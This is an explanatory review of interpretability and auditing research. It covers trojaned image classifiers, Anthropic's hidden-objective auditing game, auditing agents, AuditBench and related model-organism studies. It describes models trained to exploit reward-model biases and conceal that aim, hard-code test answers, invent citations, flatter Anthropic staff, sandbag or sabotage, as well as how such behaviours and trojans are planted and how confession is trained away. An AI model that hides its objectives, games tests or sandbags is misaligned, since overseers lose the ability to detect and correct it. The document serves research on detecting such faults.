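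Denain and Steinhardt tested four saliency methods and caricatures, a form of feature visualisation that exaggerates what one layer responds to in a photograph. Every method detected at least nine of the ten models with anomalies the researchers call stark, such as training on very noisy images. But most of these models also did noticeably worse on ordinary test images. Training on noise, for example, cut accuracy to 40% or less, which a standard accuracy test would reveal without a saliency map.

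The other 14 models had subtler faults, which mostly left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The number detected was:

| Fault | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger (6 models) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some training images (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
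| Faces blurred in training (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With other measures of visual difference, a few methods caught one of the models in the last two rows, but the overall pattern was the same.

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the score was higher for the images that a model mishandled. For models with hidden triggers, integrated gradients succeeded at this test, but its success depended on someone supplying the trigger. Given only ordinary photographs, the method had detected just one of the six models. When half the photographs contained the trigger, it separated those photographs from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.94 for all six models.

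The researchers deliberately made their tests easy. Unlike the test models, real models differ in more than their random starting points, and half of the hidden triggers appeared in 30% to 50% of the training data. Failing these tests is therefore strong evidence against a tool, but passing them is only weak evidence that it works.

### Twelve trojans

In 2023, Stephen Casper, the critic of Anthropic's SAE study, and his co-authors built a benchmark around people finding the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong answer. There were four of each type:

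- A *patch* trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- A *style* trojan responds to the texture of the whole image. The network calls anything redrawn in the style of elephant skin "ice cream".
- A *natural-feature* trojan responds to an object that happens to be in the scene, so a photograph containing a fork may become a "cicada".

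Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class of image. For instance, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans but did not have this effect on other classes. To plant each patch or style trojan, the researchers altered and relabelled about one training image in 3,000. For the natural features, they changed only the labels, on about one image in 1,500. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network could not simply learn to detect sharp borders. Afterwards, the patch and style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural-feature trojans worked on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

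The first test ran 16 saliency methods on images that already contained the patch, an advantage a real investigator would lack. It measured how well each method's maps correlated with the patch's true position over 100 images, and compared the results with those of an edge detector. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently, and five other methods beat it modestly on average.

Occlusion is a black-box method that covers one part of the image at a time and records how the classifier's answer changes. Four of the five runners-up also alter the input, and only the plain gradient map uses the network's internals. Using the network's internals therefore brought little benefit on this task.

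Denain and Steinhardt read the result more favorably, noting in a later version of their paper that most of the methods roughly located the trigger. Both readings can be true, because a method can point to the right area and still do no better than a program that uses no information about the model.

### Why a saliency map cannot show an absent fork

A saliency map can only mark features that are present in the image. If no image in the dataset contains a fork, a developer could inspect every map without learning that forks affect the classifier's output.

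Using the gradient does not solve this problem. Suppose a trojaned network and a clean one give identical scores to every image without a fork. A tiny change to the pixels of a beach scene does not produce a fork, so the two networks also agree on all the slightly altered versions. Their gradients, and therefore their gradient maps, are equal. In practice, planting a trojan affects the network more widely, which is presumably how caricatures flagged all six of Denain and Steinhardt's triggered models from ordinary photographs. But the flag shows only that a model is unusual, so an investigator would still have to find the trigger.

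If the dataset does contain forks, the developer can simply run the network on the photographs, look at those it labels "cicada", and notice the forks. Casper and colleagues argue that saliency tools are weak for debugging because they cannot work without images that include the trigger, and when a developer has such images, direct inspection may work as well.

### Building the trigger from scratch

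Feature-synthesis tools construct an image that produces a chosen answer. A typical one starts with a random patch δ and adjusts it to increase

E[log *p*(target class | *x* with δ pasted in)] − λ*R*(δ),

where the average E runs over many photographs *x*, positions and distortions of the patch, and *R* penalises patches that look like noise. If the target is "cicada" and the network has learned the trojan, the patch may come to resemble a fork. It may also come to resemble an insect, since real cicadas raise the score too.

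Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones. The best existing tool adjusts the internal activations of an image generator, which makes the patches look more like real objects. One new tool retrains the generator. The other, SNAFUE, makes synthetic patches and then searches a collection of about 265,000 natural images for those that produce similar activations in the network. This search partly brings back the dependence on a dataset, because SNAFUE can't return a feature that the collection lacks. Even when the researchers added the four true patches to the collection, SNAFUE included the right one in its top ten only twice.

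To score the tools, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people, with a separate group of 100 for each tool and another for all nine together. For each trojan, participants saw ten synthesised images and chose which of eight options they resembled. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The percentages who chose the right trigger were:

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
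| TABOR, an earlier trojan detector | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature visualisation, best version | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Adjusted generator activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The overall figure of 49% averages over very different results. With all the tools, people recognised about four in five natural features but did worse than chance on styles. Each tool's success also varied widely between trojans. When the tool adjusted the generator's activations, 98% of people identified the fork, compared with 1% when it retrained the generator. For the strawberry patch, the figures were 10% and 69%. An investigator who doesn't know the answer can't tell which tool to believe, and pooling the tools improved the average by only two points,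 which was not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues tried feature visualisation on both the output unit for the target class and the ten inner neurons that most increased its activation. The best version with inner neurons scored 24%, against 37% for the output unit. They suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern across many neurons. They also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but its average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21% for any tool.

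### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One challenge was to beat the 49% record, and a team led by Jieun Yun did so with an improved version of the retrained generator. The other was to identify, by any means, four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret.

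The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson each found all four, two other entries found three, and an entry that used SNAFUE found one. These results are better evidence than the survey because entrants had to name the object themselves rather than choose it from a list of eight.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, does not synthesise images. It learns to translate the CLIP representation of a word *w* into a direction *v*<sub>w</sub> in the classifier's activations. It then calculates

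∇<sub>h</sub>*f*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>,

which estimates how much the score for class *c* would rise if the activations *h* moved towards that word. Many words will score highly for innocent reasons, so the method does the same for an ordinary network without trojans and ranks words by the difference. A word such as "carrot" stands out if only the trojaned network links it to drums.

Yun's team also used differences between the trojaned network and a clean one. Both perfect entries did this, which makes sense because subtracting a clean network removes most of what the class normally looks like. But a developer whose model picked up a flaw in ordinary training usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

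No entry solved the style trojans. Casper and colleagues think either current tools handle styles badly or people cannot recognise these triggers from pictures.

### How much like real debugging?

Naming the fork counts as a diagnosis because it lets people predict which photographs the network will get wrong. The researchers can also count how many people reach the right answer, so a picture that leads 99 out of 100 people to the wrong object rightly fails, however beautiful it is.

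The task is still easier than most debugging. Each trojan has a single trigger, which the researchers chose to be easy to recognise, and Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create unusually strong associations. The tools also start with the target class, such as "cicada", whereas a developer would ordinarily have to search all 1,000 classes.

Multiple choice adds a different kind of error. TABOR's images looked like noise, yet 45% of people correctly chose jellybeans for one of the style trojans, probably because jellybeans looked more like noise than the other options. People can also pick wrong options for this reason, so 12.5% is only a rough baseline. Showing meaningless images to a separate group would have given a better baseline.

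The survey also did not include people who investigated without a synthesis tool. They might have done well on the natural features. The trojaned network mistakes about 31% of images containing forks for cicadas, so someone could run it on a large collection of varied photographs and look through everything it labels "cicada". Synthesis is most useful for triggers such as a smiley patch or an elephant-skin texture, which this method would miss because ordinary photographs seldom contain them.

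The benchmark also did not test whether explanations help users repair a model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* had proposed in 2021 that users suggest corrections after seeing an explanation, and that researchers score the explanation by how much the model's test performance improves.

Finally, ResNet-50 is tiny by current standards and can output only one of 1,000 labels. A hidden behaviour in a language model may appear only over a long conversation, and a list of eight pictures could not cover the possibilities. Researchers who plant such behaviours therefore have to let investigators ask their own questions and describe the fault in their own words.

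## Hidden behaviours in language models, investigated blind by people and AI agents

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an influential auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, with four teams of researchers as the investigators. Later games replaced the researchers with AI agents, which made it practical to compare many tools on many models.

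### A model that plays to its graders

Developers often train a chatbot using a second network called a reward model. People rate the chatbot's answers, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them, which may be one source of ordinary sycophancy.

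Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku an extreme form of this fault. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that add chocolate to recipes, recommend films or encourage voting, whether or not these suit the question. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases but held a few back. The finished model also acted on the held-back biases, which it had seen only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models. The researchers also trained it to hide that aim when questioned.

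The game tests diagnosis because, to win, a team had to name the objective behind all the odd behaviours. A team that reported only the chocolate would have found just a symptom. Knowing the objective also lets a team predict behaviours it has not yet seen.

Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, unusual styles of prompting and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

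It is hard to say how much the SAEs added, because every team that could use the model's internals also had the training data. The invented documents in that data explain the behaviour outright, so a team that notices chocolate in a curry can search for chocolate and find an article that blames reward models. A team can also find these documents less directly with an SAE, because a feature that is active when the model adds the chocolate may also be active on the documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that the interpretability tools in the earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the behaviour to the training data.

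The SAE had another advantage because its training text included the planted documents, which gave it a chance to learn features for exactly this material. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and examined it with an SAE trained on ordinary chat.

Among the 20 most active features, the researchers found one that was active on the planted documents and also when the model recommended films, used needless decimal places or exploited other biases. But in the original Llama model, this feature mostly responded to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, and only sometimes to text about AI. An auditor who looked it up would have had little reason to think of reward models. The researchers already knew the answer when they picked out the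 feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

The replication also shows how much a black-box result can depend on the model's training. Marks and colleagues had prompted their model to write in a voice other than the assistant's. Two versions of this technique revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. On the replica, which was separately trained not to confess, both rates fell to nearly zero.

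### Replacing the teams with agents

A team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Auditors also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to recruit a large sample. Three of the four attempts in the original game succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate for such teams anywhere between about 19% and 99%.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. Because an agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, researchers can repeat the same investigation many times and compare the success rate with and without a tool.

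Bricken and colleagues' investigator could chat with the model from the 2025 game, apply interpretability tools to it and search its training data. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early idea, so they ran many investigations in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Some of this gain may come from repetition alone. If attempts were independent, at least one in a batch of four would succeed 43% of the time, though the right answer would still have to be recognised.

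Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. It also acknowledges that the team developed the agent on the same game used to test it, so the success rates may be too high. The agents sometimes failed where a person would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation, so their results are limited evidence of how well the tools would help human auditors.

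In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the game without the training data to test natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in free text. The researchers trained both the NLAs and the SAEs for this test on generic data that did not include the planted documents. Agents with NLAs found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

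This is better evidence of uplift than the human game, because the agents could not find the answer through the training data. Working without that data also matters in practice, since the data responsible for a real fault may be rare or may not exist as a separate set of documents. But the agents with NLAs failed at least 85% of the time, and the test covers only one model. Anthropic calls the game a toy and interprets the results cautiously.

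### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

Testing a tool on a single target model cannot show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B. All the copies play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Several of the behaviours are faults that ordinary users might encounter. One set of models invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. Another agrees with users' errors, both small and egregious. A third, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that just contains the expected answers to the tests and presents it as a full solution. Other behaviours are stranger, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or becoming more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

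The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript distillation* trains the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The model then shows the same behaviour when it plays the role of PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked. In the March 2026 account of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts on about 9%. A model that admits its fault is too easy to diagnose, so the researchers discouraged confession, again in two ways. Both started with an automated system that elicited confessions and a language model that rewrote the replies to remove the confessions.

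The milder method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the target to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses the rewritten replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. Combining the two ways of planting each of the 14 behaviours with the two ways of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

Even a careful benchmark can contain faults that nobody planted. While checking transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models did not stop at the end of their answer and went on to write the user's next message as well. They traced this to a bug in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and ran all the experiments again. (The figures below come from the corrected version and differ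 a little from those in the first release.)

A tool can also fail because the model barely shows the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 Llama models show their planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model does. They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests its own method on only seven of these, chosen by checking how clearly the models showed their planted behaviours against criteria fixed in advance. The main *AuditBench* results do not use the Qwen models, but anyone who tests a new tool on them would be wise to make a similar check.

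### Thirteen sets of tools

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always write instructions for the target, send it messages and hold long conversations. In each of the other 12 set-ups, it also gets one extra tool. After the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The agent investigates every target 16 times with each set-up, for 896 runs per set-up.

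Ordinary chat with a model is a respectable baseline because it reliably exposes behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond.

The black-box tools give the agent other ways to get text from the target. The agent can write the start of the target's answer (prefilling), have the target write a user's message (user sampling), or have it continue plain text outside the chat format (text completion). In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. The agent can also read summaries from Petri, an automated system that holds conversations with a model and flags the worrying ones.

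| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and none is useful without its scaffold. The best one's advantage comes almost entirely from models trained on documents. It succeeded on 86.6% of attempts when those models were trained against confession with SFT, and on 82.6% when they were trained with KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on transcripts.

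Two of the five white-box tools steer the target, one towards honesty and the other towards the state it is in when someone has written the start of a confession for it. The other three report SAE features, an activation oracle's answers, or the output of a *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer.

Whether a tool appears to work can depend on how the flaw was planted. On the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and then with SFT, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to an average of 46.9% with these five tools. On models trained on transcripts with SFT, the two rates were within a percentage point of each other. On KTO-trained models, the white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 points for targets trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on transcripts.

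The tools behind the 46.9% average varied widely in performance. Steering towards honesty scored 11 points below ordinary chat on these same targets, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the strongest of these four. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

### Was the comparison fair?

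The black-box tools had an advantage over the white-box tools because an agent can give a scaffolded tool a hint, such as "try questions about medicine", and receive a hundred new results. But the SAE, activation oracle and logit lens tools return the same readings every time, taken from 50 general prompts that the researchers chose in advance, so an agent that notices something odd in a conversation cannot check which features were active at that moment. This is a serious limitation for tools meant to explain particular failures, and *AuditBench* does not show how well they would perform without it.

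The results may favour the tools in another respect. Sheshadri and colleagues chose settings such as steering strengths and filters for SAE features by trying them on 12 of the targets. Six of these are among the 14 targets in the easiest group, where the white-box tools did best. Without a separate average for the other eight, it is hard to know how much of the rise to 46.9% would remain on models not used for tuning.

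Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, because wrong guesses carry no penalty. An investigator who never spoke to the target and always submitted the same ten common faults would score 3/14, or about 21%, if three of them (say flattery, deference and emotional attachment) matched behaviours on the list. The comparison between tools remains valid, since every set-up gets ten guesses, but an absolute score of 35.5% is less impressive than it would be with a single guess.

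The best tool for one set of behaviours may work poorly for another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an auditing agent that investigated 163 models with planted clinical biases. All three of the study's white-box tools helped when the bias concerned race, but steering made the agent distinctly worse when the bias concerned age. *Pando* (2026) finds that questioning a model works at least as well as any white-box method when the model explains its own behaviour faithfully.

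### The model that disliked AI regulation

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about regulating AI, which appears when a conversation is about specific legislation. In the version of the model trained on documents with SFT, the agent found this behaviour in only one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. Most conversations don't mention AI laws, so the agent rarely saw the behaviour.

With SAEs, the agent succeeded in eight of 16. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, although the 50 prompts were general. These features led the agent to ask the target about several areas of policy. The target's answers were more critical of rules for AI than of other rules, and the agent reported the bias.

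This is much stronger evidence that SAEs are useful than a display of appealing features, because the agent did not know the answer, the features led it to ask questions it would otherwise have missed, and the target's replies could have proved it wrong. The difference between one success and eight is also unlikely to be luck. If a paper on SAEs had reported only this result, a reader might reasonably have concluded that SAEs are the right tool for finding such a bias.

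The other results from the same model change that conclusion:

| Set-up | Correct runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 |
| SAEs | 8 |
| Activation oracles | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

SAEs helped, but an activation oracle helped more, and two scaffolded black-box tools, which do not use the model's internals, did at least as well as the oracle (a difference of one run in 16 is too small to be meaningful). The black-box tools would have been the natural choice for a developer looking for this bias.

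The case also has an outsized effect on the averages. Seven extra successes in 16 runs, on one of 14 models, add

(7/16) × (1/14) ≈ 3.1%

to the SAE tool's score for the easiest group. For activation oracles the same calculation gives 5.8 percentage points. Since SAEs brought little benefit to the group as a whole, they can have added little on the other 13 models, and may have done harm on some. The regulation model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers tuned the tools.

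Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a case where no white-box tool helped. Some targets give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everybody else, so an auditor who does not mention Anthropic sees nothing unusual. Using scaffolded user sampling, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents with SFT, and in 14 of 16 on its counterpart trained on transcripts. The messages that the target wrote in the user's place often claimed to come from people at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the target treated users from different AI companies. The method worked because the target reproduced part of its training data, so it might not reveal a flaw that arose in some other way.

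### Why a useful tool may not help

Full investigations take a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model reads the tool's output and makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour without talking to the target. In the other, a judge who knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. A tool passes this test on a model if at least 10% of its output is judged strong evidence.

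Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One problem is that agents do not use their tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Even on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Agents with prefilling often started the target's answer with words it would probably have produced anyway. The scaffolds help because they make these decisions for the agent, which presumably explains most of the difference between 35% and 58% for text completion.

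Another cause is noise, which can distract an agent from an approach that was working. Steering targets towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Petri also distracted agents. Its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so agents that read its summaries looked for traits such as self-preservation, and they questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. They found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with ordinary chat, but found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60.

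The third cause is that recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. For example, when agents investigated the models that hard-code test cases, the SAE tool returned a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This is an excellent clue for someone who already knows that the model cheats on such problems, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. To catch the fault, they would have had to set an impossible problem and check whether the model's code solved it or merely contained the expected outputs, and nothing in the feature's description suggests that test.

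Agents can also fail to use black-box evidence. In one planted behaviour, the model becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

The gap is a reason to distrust any test in which the judge knows the answer. A feature about programming formats looks like a success in hindsight, as a hand-picked example does, but it did not lead the agents to the fault. The tools are only partly to blame, since a more capable agent, or a person with experience of programming contests, might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and say their own tools could be better designed.

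So far, there is little evidence that agents benefit from white-box tools outside a few cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that activation oracles have not given interpretability agents clear gains. Karvonen and colleagues add that improvements from these tools on planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

### Training a model to report its own behaviour

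If thinking of the right hypothesis is the hard part, a tool that states one in plain words should have an advantage. To build such a tool, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with its own known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making errors only when correcting spelling. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. They hoped the adapter would also work on models with behaviours not used in its training.

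On *AuditBench*, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But in the latest version of the benchmark, which uses the corrected models, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%. Most of the adapter's lead may therefore have disappeared, but confirming this would require testing both tools on the same targets.

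Shenoy and colleagues also applied the adapter to the replica of the 2025 model. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 general questions named 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models. An auditor relying on these answers would have had a long and accurate list of biases but not their cause, and would have lost under the rules of the original game.

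The same thing happened with nine models that had been trained differently, to comply with encoded harmful requests. A program that summarised the adapter's answers identified the willingness to comply at least once for seven of the models, but none of the answers mentioned the codes. A developer would have learned that something was badly wrong but not which inputs triggered it.

Kane and colleagues propose a tool for a later stage of an audit, when the investigator already suspects something. They train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but allow only a fraction *p* of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer weights than one that does not. If *e*(*p*) is how strongly the behaviour appears after this training, they calculate

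*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1),

which compares the result with what unrestricted training achieves. A value near 1 at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was there already.

The method separated the seven *AuditBench* models that had passed the check from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter weights could change. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that dislikes AI regulation, the examples were dismissive of internal safety checks and in favour of releasing powerful models quickly. The method is therefore a promising way to confirm a suspicion about a model, but investigators need another way to form that suspicion. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

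### Accusing an innocent model

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and an agent loses no points when nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A developer who audits a real model does not know whether there is anything to find, and false alarms waste time. This calls for particular caution with tools that describe a model's suspected faults in words. When Shenoy and colleagues used their adapter on *AuditBench* models that do not sandbag (deliberately underperform), 15.8% of its answers claimed some form of sandbagging. The figure was 33.0% on two models that do sandbag, which ten detection methods had failed to catch in an earlier auditing game. The difference is informative, but a single answer claiming sandbagging is very weak evidence that a model sandbags.

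Some games include innocent models for this reason. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person worked with an auditing agent to examine models that might have been trained to sabotage Anthropic. They correctly identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two benign models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so the task was easier than those in *AuditBench*, but an auditor could not pass it by accusing every model.

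## How results change with the way a flaw is planted and the evidence supplied

A flaw that testers plant through brief training may be easier to detect than one a model picks up in ordinary training. If so, a tool could do well in an auditing game but help little with real flaws. *AuditBench* hinted at this, because its white-box tools helped mainly with flaws planted through documents. Other researchers have since planted the same behaviour in several ways, or controlled exactly what evidence each tool receives.

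### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the same models before fine-tuning, the extra training that planted the behaviour. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both versions and recorded the activations at a middle layer. For each of the first five tokens, they then calculated the average difference,

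δ = mean(*h*<sub>tuned</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>).

Although the passages were unrelated to the planted behaviour, the researchers could tell from the differences what the training had been about. When they added δ to a tuned model's activations, the model produced text much like its training data. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. With δ added, its response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included a "cozy cat coffee". The researchers also converted δ into words, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the type of model.

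An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify the purpose of the training. When it had the words and the steered text and could ask the models five questions, it identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms. The best black-box agent, which could ask 50 questions, managed 39%. The agent with the tool reached 82% even without asking any questions.

Identifying the broad purpose requires little detail, however. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent only had to say that the training concerned cakes. It reached one of the top two grades, which require specific details, for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the black-box agent. The topic gives an investigator a useful lead but does not explain any behaviour. For example, knowing that a model has read a lot about cakes is not enough to predict that it will recommend an oven temperature of 450°F.

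Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces came from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original activation:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *Ph*<sub>original</sub> + (*I* − *P*)*h*<sub>tuned</sub>, where *P* = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

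If the explanation is right, this change should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model. A Gemma model got worse on its training documents but did not improve on ordinary text.

The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace of this kind, so a tool that relies on such traces might miss a fault that comes from broad training. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training of model organisms. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones already weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged better than the grade for naming the topic. But the mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in a small Llama model. It is therefore hard to tell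 how much of the tool's failure was due to the more realistic training and how much to the planted flaw being weaker.

### One quirk, seven ways to plant it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these two explanations by planting each of three harmless quirks in different ways but at the same strength. One set of models believes eight false facts about baking cakes, another favours Italian dishes when the subject is food, and a third brings up submarines when the subject is military.

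Six of the seven training methods start from a finished chatbot. The researchers trained it on example conversations, on invented documents, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They tried each method with the quirk data alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data added.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, builds the quirk into normal post-training. OLMo, an open language model, has public training data that includes about 378,000 preference pairs. The researchers changed or added pairs so that fewer than 2.5% of the total carried the quirk, then reran the whole preference-training stage. This is closer to how a real fault might arise, since a developer's data could easily contain a small share of biased examples among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

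The researchers made 42 models by combining seven methods, three quirks and two base models (OLMo2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-1B). They made another 19 by repeating some of these combinations with the data in a different order or from a different source, for a total of 61. They also made 96 distilled copies, each by training a clean model on a quirky model's replies. Each copy used a different base model from the quirky model, because a copy with the same base can pick up traits that do not appear in the replies, as the cat-loving model did.

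### Why the behaviour rates have to match

Suppose a tool identifies the submarine quirk far more often in a model trained on conversations than in one trained on preference pairs. If the first model mentions submarines in 80% of its replies about war and the second in 25%, we can infer very little about the training methods from this comparison. The first model may simply have changed more, making the quirk easier for any tool to detect.

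Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 relevant prompts. They adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until the different versions of each quirk appeared at roughly the same rate. In the main results, every version came within six percentage points of the integrated one, except for two OLMo cake models that fell slightly below that range.

The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared outside their subjects. The trained models in the main results showed them in at most 1% of replies to general prompts. The researchers also had a language model read ordinary replies on unrelated topics and try to guess the quirk. It usually failed, but it did moderately well on the OLMo models trained on documents about submarines. The researchers left these models out of the main results because a tool could have diagnosed them from the text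 of their replies alone.

The matching applies only within each quirk, so typical rates differed between quirks, at about 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. It is also based only on whether the quirk appears, so a reply that mentions a submarine in passing counts the same as one that is almost entirely about submarines.

### What the tools could read

The researchers tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which refines the logit lens by correcting for differences between layers. In the main tests, they applied each tool to the difference between the activations of a model with a quirk and those of an earlier version without it.

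The submarine models based on OLMo show how much the training method can matter. The last column below gives the probability that the logit lens assigned to words related to the quirk, at the layer with the strongest readings:

| Training method | Shows the quirk | Probability on relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
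| Conversations, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

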